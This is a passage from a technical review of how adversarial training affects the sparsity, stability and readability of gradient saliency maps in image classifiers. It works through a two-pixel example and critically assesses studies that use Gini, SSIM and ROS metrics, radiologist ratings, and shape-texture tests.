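where $\lambda$ grows with the budget. At $\epsilon \approx 0.64$, $\lambda$ is 1 and the weights are $(1, -0.4)$, the same as with random training noise of variance 1. That noise has a typical length of 1.4, more than twice the length of the adversarial perturbation.

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, suppose the weight on the second pixel is negative. The attacker then lowers the first pixel of every positive image by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$, which moves the class mean to $(1 - \epsilon, \epsilon)$. The best weights for the shifted classes are

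$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 - \epsilon \\ \epsilon \end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 - 1.8\epsilon \\ -(0.8 - 1.8\epsilon) \end{pmatrix}$$

The second weight reaches zero at $\epsilon = 4/9$. With a larger budget, the formula would make it positive, but the attacker would then push the second pixel the other way. The weight therefore stays at zero until the budget reaches 1, when the classes become indistinguishable.

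| Training | Weights | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under that attack | Standard classifier under that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $(1, -0.8)$ | 95.2% | | |
| $\ell_2$, $\epsilon \approx 0.64$ | $(1, -0.4)$ | 91.7% | 67% | 62% |
| $\ell_2$, $\epsilon \approx 0.91$ | $(1, -0.08)$ | 85.7% | 54% | 39% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.30$ | $(1, -0.57)$ | 94.0% | 79% | 78% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 4/9$ | $(1, 0)$ | 84.1% | 71% | 63% |

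After adversarial training, the gradient map shows only the pixel that carries the class. The map is faithful to the new classifier, but that classifier no longer cancels the noise and makes more than three times as many mistakes on clean images (15.9% instead of 4.8%).

Minimal-norm training has no equally simple solution, but a simplified version does. This version maximises the average distance to the boundary, counting distances for misclassified images as negative. That average is $w^T\mu/\|w\|_*$, which is largest at $(1, 0)$ for both norms. The margin method of Ding and colleagues trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way and stops increasing an image's distance from the boundary once it reaches a set maximum, so it would probably leave some weight on the second pixel.

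### Why $\ell_\infty$ training gives sparse gradients

The norms differ more clearly when the noise in each pixel is independent. If pixel $i$ has class mean $a_i$ and noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, the best weights under attack are

$$\ell_\infty:\; w_i \propto \frac{\mathrm{sign}(a_i)\max(|a_i| - \epsilon,\, 0)}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \ell_2:\; w_i \propto \frac{a_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda}$$

If three pixels have means 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and equal variances, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 gives weights proportional to 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so the weakest pixel disappears from the map. An $\ell_2$ budget keeps the weights proportional to 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the map does not change.

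Chalasani and colleagues find the same threshold by analyzing a single training step. In a one-layer model whose features are independent within each class, a weight whose feature has $|a_i| < \epsilon$ shrinks on average, and it shrinks faster the further $|a_i|$ is below $\epsilon$. If the weight reaches exactly zero, the next step moves it away, so in practice it stays close to zero.

Chalasani and colleagues' result depends heavily on the assumption that features are independent. In the two-pixel problem the second pixel has $a_2 = 0$, so by their result any budget would shrink its weight to zero. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, however, the best weight is still $-0.69$, because the pixel cancels noise. Chalasani and colleagues suggest grouping correlated features and treating the groups as independent, but this would be hard for photographs, where almost every pixel correlates with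 its neighbours.

The threshold also removes real evidence when it is spread thinly over many pixels. A classifier that uses a hundred independent pixels, each with mean 0.1 and variance 1, gets 84.1% of images right, the same as the first pixel alone gives in the two-pixel problem. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget just above 0.1 sets all hundred weights to zero. A sparse map therefore shows which features are strong enough to survive the attack, but the class may also depend on weaker ones.

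Chalasani and colleagues tested how adversarial training with fixed $\ell_\infty$ budgets affects integrated gradients. In a one-layer model, integrated gradients give each pixel a score proportional to its weight times its distance from the reference image, so sparse weights lead directly to sparse maps. As expected, for logistic regression on a spam dataset, an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights did nearly as well as adversarial training, raising the Gini index by 0.10 compared with 0.12. The penalty did far worse in convolutional networks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, it raised the index by 0.008 and lowered accuracy by 3.4%, while adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and lowered accuracy by 4.7%. A deep network's gradient is a sum of many products of weights. Adversarial training acts on that sum directly, while the penalty makes the individual weights sparse,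 which does not make the sum sparse.

Lunk and colleagues, in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, go beyond linear models. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with two classes, trained on the ordinary loss plus weight decay plus a term for how far an attacker within the budget can move the score. As the data and the width of the network grow, and the budget and the weight decay shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as good as any on the loss. Where several are equally good, they approach one that minimises

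$$\text{average of } \|\nabla f(x)\|_* \;+\; \alpha \times \text{complexity of } f$$

where $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget, and complexity is the least weight decay that a network computing $f$ could incur. (More precisely, the theorem guarantees this for a subsequence of the networks.) The penalty breaks ties, in other words, and for $\ell_\infty$ attacks it breaks them in favour of a small $\ell_1$ norm.

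They illustrate this with points in a plane where labels inside a central square are random with equal odds, so all boundaries through the square are equally accurate. Standard training gave a jagged boundary, $\ell_\infty$ training gave one mostly parallel to the axes, and $\ell_2$ training gave a roughly diagonal one. Where a boundary is parallel to an axis, its gradient has only one nonzero component. A gradient of length 1 then has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, compared with 1.41 for a diagonal boundary.

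The theorem does not closely match ordinary adversarial training, because its objective matches the usual worst-case loss only for special loss functions, which do not include cross-entropy. Cross-entropy does satisfy the theorem's conditions, but only one score minimizes its expected value for each input, the logarithm of the odds between the classes, so there are no equally good solutions to choose between. In the two-pixel problem, for example, the weights return to $(1, -0.8)$ as the $\ell_\infty$ budget shrinks to zero. Lunk and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty. In practice, a network is trained on a finite number of images, which many functions fit equally well, and the budget is not vanishingly small. The first-order penalty then explains sparsity more directly than the theorem does.

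Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a range of fixed $\ell_\infty$ budgets and five random seeds each, and measured published ResNet-50s for ImageNet. Even small budgets, which left accuracy about where standard training put it, lowered the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient markedly and pushed more of its components below a fixed threshold. A gradient that merely shrinks would do that too, so they also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size:

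$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

for a gradient with $d$ components. It is 0 when all components are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. It rose with the budget on both datasets. In two-layer networks that told frogs from ships, the closest match to the theorem, it was 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training on the theorem's own objective. Few components were exactly zero in the ImageNet networks. Most were merely very small.

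On CIFAR-10, training on $\ell_2$ perturbations lowered the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient but barely changed its Hoyer sparsity, which fell slightly as the budget grew. This is strong evidence for the dual-norm explanation, since general effects of robustness should appear with either norm. In the two-pixel classifier, $\ell_2$ training does raise Hoyer sparsity, from 0.02 to 0.28 at a budget of 0.64, because it pulls the weights towards the class mean, which lies on one pixel in that problem. In photographs, the average difference between classes is spread over many pixels, so the same pull should not make the gradient sparse.

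Anyone who wants sparse maps should therefore train on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The argument for minimal-norm $\ell_\infty$ training uses the same algebra, but nobody seems to have tested it empirically.

### Why gradients come to resemble objects

Robust networks trained with $\ell_2$ budgets also have gradients that look like objects, so sparsity cannot be the whole story. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measure resemblance to the image by the alignment

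$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^T \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}$$

where $S$ is the score of the predicted class. For a linear two-class model without a constant term, this is precisely the $\ell_2$ distance from the image to the boundary, so a more robust model must have a gradient that points more nearly along the image. For the image $(1, 0)$, both quantities are 0.78 with weights $(1, -0.8)$ and 0.93 with $(1, -0.4)$.

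A constant term breaks the equality. If we stored every pixel of the two-pixel images with 3 added to it, and adjusted the constant so that the classifier made the same decisions, the distance would still be 0.78 but the alignment would be 1.25. Deep ReLU networks have a constant of this kind in each linear region. Etmann and colleagues show that, to a linear approximation, the distance to the boundary is at most

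$$\alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|_2}$$

where the daggers mean that the alignment, the constant $\beta^\dagger$ and the gradient $g^\dagger$ all belong to the difference between the predicted class and its nearest rival. The link is tight only if the constant is small. Even then this is an upper limit on robustness, and a network can be well aligned without being robust.

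They trained networks of varying robustness by penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient, not by adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary, and the alignment term's share of the limit above rose from under 0.55 to almost 0.85, so the more robust networks behaved more like the linear model. On MNIST, the alignment levelled off in the most robust networks, at the point where the constant began to dominate.

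For individual images, distance and alignment were correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. In the ImageNet models, $x^T \nabla S$ was also negative for about half the images, meaning that the gradient pointed away from the image. The alignment formula hides this by taking the absolute value. Rising alignment on ImageNet shows that the gradient is more related to the image on average, but it is weak evidence that any particular map follows its object.

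Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel values, and that random static lies off it. They split the gradient at each image into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and propose that gradients look meaningful when the perpendicular part is small. They prove that a small perpendicular part is equivalent to the model being relatively insensitive to small off-manifold noise. The proof is short because small random noise changes the output in proportion to the gradient's length in the directions of the noise. The equivalence therefore restates the property without explaining why training would produce it.

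They explain that training against an attacker, or with a gradient penalty, pushes the network's sensitivity down equally in all directions, but the network needs to respond to changes along the data manifold to classify the training images. Sensitivity off the manifold therefore falls first. The corner pixels of MNIST are a simple case. They are always black in the training images, so standard training leaves their weights at their random starting values. An attacker brightens or darkens these pixels to exploit those weights. Because the pixels now vary, training can drive the weights down.

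The effect is milder in the two-pixel problem, where images vary a lot along $(1, 1)$, with variance 1.8, and little along $(1, -1)$, with variance 0.2. The most accurate classifier divides the class mean's component in each direction by the variance, which favours $(1, -1)$ by a factor of 9. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.64 adds 1 to both variances and cuts the factor to 2.3. The low-variance direction's share of the squared gradient falls from 99% to 84%. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the directions with little variance are mostly fine detail. This is a plausible reason why robust gradients are less noisy and keep broader shapes, even when they don't become sparse.

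On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. ResNet-18s trained with little or no regularisation were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As training put more weight on robustness, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point both fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. They found this pattern with gradient penalties, noise-based smoothing and fixed-budget $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

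They also compared each gradient with the direction that would make the image more probable for its class under a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. The comparison is a fair test of whether a gradient looks like part of a natural image. It is a weaker test of class-discriminative content, because a generator also has to model backgrounds.

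They distinguish a signal, the pixels that carry the class, from a distractor, whose values are independent of the class. They state as a theorem that the best possible classifier has zero gradient on the distractor. The two-pixel problem is a counterexample. The second pixel has the same distribution in both classes, so it is a distractor, yet the best possible classifier gives it a weight of $-0.8$. The theorem needs the further condition that the distractor is unrelated to the noise in the signal. Their argument that robust linear models give no weight to pixels uncorrelated with the label omits the same condition. When suppressors are present, a zero gradient on the distractor is a sign that the model has moved away from the most accurate classifier.

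Only one experiment controlled the distractor, by adding a letter "A" to MNIST digits. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger in a robust network. The letter was presumably unrelated to variation in the digit, so the experiment does not test the harder case where the two are related.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, model each image as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained on such images learns useful features, but that each is contaminated with a faint mixture of nearly all the others, which they call a dense mixture. This mixture does little harm to accuracy on clean images, because each contains too few features to activate it much, but an attacker can perturb an image in the direction of the whole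 mixture.

Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 perpendicular features of length 1, and a neuron responds to one of them with weight 1 and to every feature with an extra 0.005. These extra weights form a mixture of length 0.5. An image of length 1 made of 100 features, with random signs, changes the neuron's input through the mixture by about 0.005. A perturbation a tenth as long as the image, aimed along the mixture, changes it by 0.05. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the rest of the neuron's weights nearly unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, starting from standard weights and using a fixed $\ell_2$ budget. Most neurons' weights kept a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more with their earlier values, and the filters looked cleaner.

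A gradient map is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, so purer filters should give a map with more recognisable parts. The mixture in the filters comes from the data and the training algorithm, not the random starting weights, so it would reappear if the network were retrained from a different start. This account does not imply that the map will be sparse over pixels, because a pure feature may cover a large area.

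The manifold account comes closest of these to explaining why gradients look like parts of objects, and purification offers a mechanism for it inside the network. Neither explains why the parts belong to the right object. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that the ordinary classification loss ensures this by orienting the boundary between classes, while the gradient penalty only smooths. Their evidence is that smoothing alone did not produce recognisable images, but one of the two networks in that comparison had collapsed and labelled everything "ship", so it had almost no gradient. The other was trained to imitate a standard network's softened probabilities, and its gradients were somewhat more recognisable than a standard network's.

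### Whether shattering itself decreases

The first-order penalty depends only on the gradient's size at the training image, so a gradient can be tiny there and still erratic a short distance away. The results for one-layer models do not show whether adversarial training steadies the gradient, because the gradient of a one-layer model points the same way everywhere and cannot shatter. Chalasani and colleagues prove that for such models adversarial training is equivalent to training for stable attributions, but their stability term measures how much the loss changes between two nearby images and how that change divides among the pixels, rather than comparing the two images' maps.

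A multi-step attack explores the whole budget, so it also finds places where the gradient grows. To second order, the worst-case loss contains

$$\delta^T g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta$$

where $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes. Training against such attacks therefore discourages some kinds of curvature. What it penalises, though, is the change in the loss and not the change in the gradient. Take the rippled score $x + 0.01\sin(500x)$ again. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker could move it by 0.031 without the ripple and by at most 0.051 with it. The ripple ruins the gradient map but adds at most two thirds to the damage, so training has a much weaker reason to remove it than the map would suggest.

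Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) report in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training markedly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They also penalised curvature directly and obtained robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, which suggests that adversarial training works partly by reducing curvature.

Low curvature of the loss can still be misleading. In the two-pixel classifier with logistic loss, halving both weights cuts the curvature at the image $(1, 0)$ from 0.32 to 0.10, although the gradient points in the same direction as before. Normalised curvature, usually defined as curvature divided by the gradient's length, is a better measure, but it also falls, from 0.94 to 0.40. A low enough normalised curvature does guarantee a steady map, because if it stays below $\kappa$ over a step of length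 $t$, the gradient can turn only by an angle whose sine is at most $\kappa t$.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports normalised curvature more than three orders of magnitude lower in robust models than in a standard one. Smaller gradients alone can hardly explain a drop that large, and it is the best evidence so far that robust training steadies the gradient. The adversarially trained model had slightly higher curvature than one trained with a gradient penalty, so generating perturbations may not be essential to this effect. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines a different kind of curvature, which is how sharply a network's internal representation bends. Adversarial training strongly reduced that too, but a straighter internal representation does not imply a steadier gradient at the pixels.

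Curvature also describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, and a ReLU network's scores have zero curvature except at the borders where the gradient jumps. The cosine between gradients at points a visible distance apart avoids both problems, but in the attack-path measurements it was lower for the model trained with the larger perturbation budget.

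## Checking that the maps are sparser, steadier and easier to read

The cosine between gradients at nearby images measures steadiness directly, but few studies of attribution maps report it. Most measure how concentrated a map is and how much it changes when the image changes, or ask people whether they can read it. Robust networks do better on most of these tests, at least when trained with a fixed perturbation budget, as all those in this section were. The strength of this evidence depends on what each test misses.

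### Measures of sparsity and stability

Chalasani and colleagues proposed the Gini index as a measure of a map's sparsity. Sort the absolute scores of the $d$ pixels from smallest to largest and call them $a_1, \dots, a_d$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{a_k}{\|a\|_1}\cdot\frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

In the two-pixel problem with partly correlated noise, the standard classifier's map, $(1, 0.8)$, has an index of 0.06. The maps $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have an index of 0.5, the highest possible with two pixels, even though $(0, 1)$ shows only the pixel without class information. The index ignores position, so shuffling a map's pixels does not change it. The index also depends on how the map is drawn. The absolute values of Gaussian static have an index of 0.41, and squaring them raises it to 0.64 without changing how the pixels rank.

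Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images window by window. To test a map's stability, researchers add Gaussian noise to an image, check that the prediction stays the same, and compare the maps before and after. For matching windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

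where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. But so do two black windows, and faint static comes close. With the usual constants for maps scaled from 0 to 1, two windows of unrelated static with equal means score 0.04 if the static has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.82 if it has a standard deviation of 0.01. A sparse map is dark almost everywhere, so it can score well even if its faint parts change completely.

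Relative output stability, or ROS, comes from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022). It divides the relative change in the map $\phi$ by the change in the logits $z$, and takes the worst case over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

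Lower values are better. The paper uses relative changes to compare attribution methods whose scores differ greatly in size. But it divides pixel by pixel, so pixels with scores near zero have a large influence. A pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%, while a drop from 0.5 to 0.25 is a change of only 50%.

The denominator of ROS also distorts comparisons between networks. Adversarial training is meant to make a network's logits move less under the same perturbation. If two maps change equally but one network's logits move half as much, that network's ROS is twice as high. Sparse maps and steady outputs therefore both put robust networks at a disadvantage on ROS, whereas sparsity helps them on SSIM.

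Neither SSIM nor ROS distinguishes important pixels from unimportant ones. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a stricter definition, under which a stable map should change little when unimportant features vary slightly. Noise over the whole image alters the important features too, so some of the change in the map that SSIM and ROS penalise may be correct.

### Standard, robust and smoothed networks compared

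Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi applied all three measures in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette in three ways: on clean images, on images perturbed within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget, and on images perturbed in the same way, but with a smoothing block added to the network.

The smoothing block takes the feature maps $A$ that an early layer produces, blurs each channel with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights and adds the result to the original:

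$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The idea is that sharp local fluctuations in the feature maps make the input gradient fluctuate too. But the unblurred $A$ still passes through, so the block encourages smoother features without guaranteeing them.

The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. Bhusal and colleagues averaged the map measures over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The removal score measures how far the model's output falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so a higher score is better.

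| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini | ROS | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust and smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
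| CIFAR-10, robust and smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, robust | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, robust and smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the map much sparser, raising its Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68. The theory of $\ell_\infty$ training predicts a change in this direction. The removal score moved only from 0.20 to 0.23, so the map did not become much better at finding the pixels that matter to the model. Clean accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points.

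SSIM under noise also improved on all three datasets, and smoothing improved it further, most clearly on Imagenette. ROS got worse, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps steadier when the input changes but less steady relative to changes in the output. That may be true, but the biases of the two measures would produce the same pattern. Reporting the numerator and denominator of ROS separately, or the cosine between the two gradients, would help distinguish these explanations.

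The benefit of smoothing varied between datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, it reversed about two thirds of the worsening in ROS. On CIFAR-10, it reversed only 0.01 of the 0.22 worsening, and placing the smoothing block after the second or third group of layers gave a slightly worse ROS than leaving it out.

Comparing two filters suggests how much of this could be chance. The paper's formula makes the Gaussian wider as the image gets wider. For a 224-pixel Imagenette image, the filter's nine weights are equal to within 0.1%, so it is effectively an averaging filter. Yet a network with an explicit averaging filter had an ROS of 2.52, and one with the "Gaussian" filter had 2.77. Unless the code differs from the formula, that gap of 0.25 reflects variation between training runs, and it is larger than the 0.14 gap between the standard and robust networks. On CIFAR-10 the two filters differ by only 0.05,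 so the rise in ROS there is more likely to be real.

The Imagenette networks are a weak test of the remedy. Under attack, the adversarially trained one classified only 12.2% of images correctly, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. One likely reason is that the attack used in training had a budget of 1/255 but a step size of 2/255, so every step ended at the edge of the budget and the search could not try intermediate values. Gong and colleagues kept 90.5% accuracy on clean images from the same dataset with a nominally larger budget.

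The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is puzzling for the opposite reason. It equals 25.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues reached at most 58.4% clean accuracy when training with a fixed budget of 24/255, so 80.5% seems too high for a budget this large. Perhaps the 0.1 applies to pixels rescaled to a wider range. The comparison of maps is still informative, but the budget should be checked before it is reused.

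### What students and radiologists saw

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 pairs of image and map, 20 for each kind of training, without being told which network produced which map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and the averages were 2.08 for the standard network, 2.99 for the robust one and 3.33 for the smoothed one. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When they saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's as the easiest to understand, 27% the robust network's and 15% the standard network's.

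The robust networks' maps were clearly easier to read, at least on these 20 images. The students also trusted the robust networks more than the standard ones, even though the robust networks made about twice as many mistakes on clean images. Clean maps can evidently increase people's confidence in a less accurate model, and the students had no way to check whether a map matched the network's reasoning.

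Radiologists can locate disease in an image, so they can judge whether a map highlights it. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists rate loss-gradient maps for 100 chest X-rays, 100 knee MRI slices and 100 lung CT images. The scale ran from 0, for no correlation between the map's bright spots and the disease, to 5, for a clear and unambiguous correlation.

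| Images | Standard | Robust, shared batch normalisation | Robust, separate batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

For the last column, Han and colleagues gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images, because these layers rely on the mean and variance of each batch, which can differ between the two. The two kinds of image shared all other weights. The network trained on the sum of the clean and adversarial losses, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005.

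Separate normalisation made the most difference on the knee scans, where there were only 3,081 slices and adversarial training with shared normalisation barely improved the maps. It also prevented most of the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. Han and colleagues found no significant difference from standard networks on their main test sets, although their network did slightly worse for some conditions on X-rays from another institution.

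A control experiment tested whether any noise in training would have the same effect. One radiologist rated chest X-ray maps from networks trained with weak random noise, strong random noise and adversarial perturbations, and the average ratings were 1.14, 1.35 and 2.14, respectively. Random noise may therefore help somewhat, but adversarial perturbations help more.

This is better evidence than the student ratings, because the readers compared each map with something they could verify. But the best average was 2.69, and a 3 meant only a "definite partial correlation". The standard and robust maps also look so different that the readers could probably tell which was which. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that such maps make diagnosis more accurate.

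### How the budget changes the picture

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the perturbations. They trained ResNet-18s to distinguish three kinds of skin lesion, using 2,400 photographs and fixed $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.5 to 9. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a budget of 4 is equivalent to changing every value by about 2.6/255.

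The standard network's gradient maps were noisy. The maps concentrated more on the lesion as the budget grew to about 4, but became noisy again at 9. Margeloiu and colleagues judged this entirely by eye and chose the examples they thought most coherent. They argued that tests based on altering the input make less sense for robust networks, which are trained to ignore alterations.

Some of the maps highlighted hairs or dark areas of the photograph. In one case, the map for a budget of 1 showed mainly hairs, and with larger budgets the emphasis moved to the lesion. The first map may have been accurate even though it looks worse, because the network may have been using the hairs. If so, discarding the map as incoherent would have hidden a fault in the network.

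Networks trained with different random seeds, which changed only the order of the training images, also gave visibly different maps. No single budget was best for every photograph, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image has its own ideal budget, usually between 3 and 5. Following that suggestion would mean choosing a different network for each image because its map looked clear, but that map wouldn't explain a diagnosis made by another network.

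They also recovered some accuracy with little extra compute. Starting from a robust network, they froze the early layers and trained the later ones on clean images at a low learning rate. When they retrained the last three of five groups of layers, accuracy rose by 3% and the maps became less noisy. This suggests that the early layers account for much of the improvement in the maps, although they again judged the maps only by eye.

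### Shape and texture

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that SmoothGrad maps of robust ResNet-18s were sparser than those of standard ones and followed the contours of objects. These clearer outlines would mean more if the network could be shown to depend on them, so Zhang and Zhu also removed either texture or shape from the photographs. They then measured how well each network classified the altered versions of images it had originally classified correctly.

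To remove texture, they repainted photographs in the style of random paintings, which keeps the outlines. On Tiny ImageNet, a standard network still recognised 7% of the repainted images, while networks adversarially trained with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 recognised 18% to 21%. On Caltech-256, a set of 257 object categories, the standard network recognised 17% and the adversarially trained networks 20% to 22%. They also undertrained a standard network so that its clean accuracy was about as low as a robust network's. It did no better than the ordinary standard network, so lower accuracy does not explain the difference.

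Zhang and Zhu cut the images into square patches and shuffled them to remove shape. This time the robust networks usually lost more accuracy than the standard ones. Filtering the Caltech-256 images produced the largest difference between the two kinds of network. With only coarse detail left, a robust network recognised 71% of the images and the standard one 16%. With only fine detail left, the figures were 4% and 17%.

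These tests do not depend on any map, so they are good evidence that the contours in robust maps reflect what the networks use. They do not show that networks should rely on shape. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that diagnosis depends more on small changes in texture than ordinary object recognition does. For such a task, a robust network's map could be easier to read because the network ignores some of the evidence.

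The type of perturbation also matters. Zhang and Zhu also trained networks on images that an attacker had warped instead of changing pixel values directly. These networks were no more resistant to ordinary attacks than standard networks, and their maps did not resemble those of the other robust networks. This is another reason to be cautious about applying fixed-budget results to minimal-norm training.

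### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to judging maps by their readability. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the logit of every class. The softmax cancels it, but the gradient of each logit changes:

$$\tilde f_i = f_i + g, \qquad \tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_k e^{f_k + g}} = p_i, \qquad \nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

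Since $g$ can be anything, a network with the same probabilities can have any logit gradient. For example, the two-pixel classifier can have one logit per class, $f_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - 0.8x_2)$ and $f_- = -f_+$. The gradient of $f_+$ is then $(0.5, -0.4)$. Adding $0.4x_2$ to both logits makes it $(0.5, 0)$, which shows only the informative pixel and looks like the result of successful adversarial training. Adding $-0.5x_1$ instead makes it $(0, -0.4)$, which shows only the other pixel. All three versions make the same predictions and are 95.2% accurate.

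The trick also works on real networks. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, by adding to every logit ten times the activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. They drew maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Maps of the logits highlighted the top left corner whether the class was a football or a maze, while maps of the probabilities did not change. Further training would not undo the modification, because the loss does not depend on what was added.

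Training can also be used to manipulate a map. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) added a term to the loss that pushed the input gradients towards an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps all became useless.

If logit gradients can be anything, it is odd that they show recognisable structure in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier is also, unintentionally, a model of what images look like. Each logit splits into two parts:

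$$f_i(x) = \log p_i(x) + \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The first part is the log-probability of the class. The second part is the same for every class, and it is the only part that changes when we add $g$. If we read the logits as describing how likely each combination of image and class is, the second part measures how typical the image is overall. A logit map can then look like the object because the network has learned what images of that class look like, even if the highlighted pixels do little to distinguish the class from others.

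To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added term that made this hidden model of images either better or worse. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients. A separate classifier recognised 59% of the images from the standard network, 73% from the network with the improved model and 16% from the one with the worsened model. The gradient maps were also clearest for the network with the improved model and noisiest for the one with the worsened model. Yet the network with the improved model was less accurate at classifying photographs, at 72.2% compared with 74.9% for the one with the worsened model.

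A simple penalty on the gradient's length did even better on the generated images, at 80%, and also gave readable maps. Adversarial training acts partly as such a penalty. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that training a network to improve its hidden model of images may have similar effects to adversarial training, but they did not test this.

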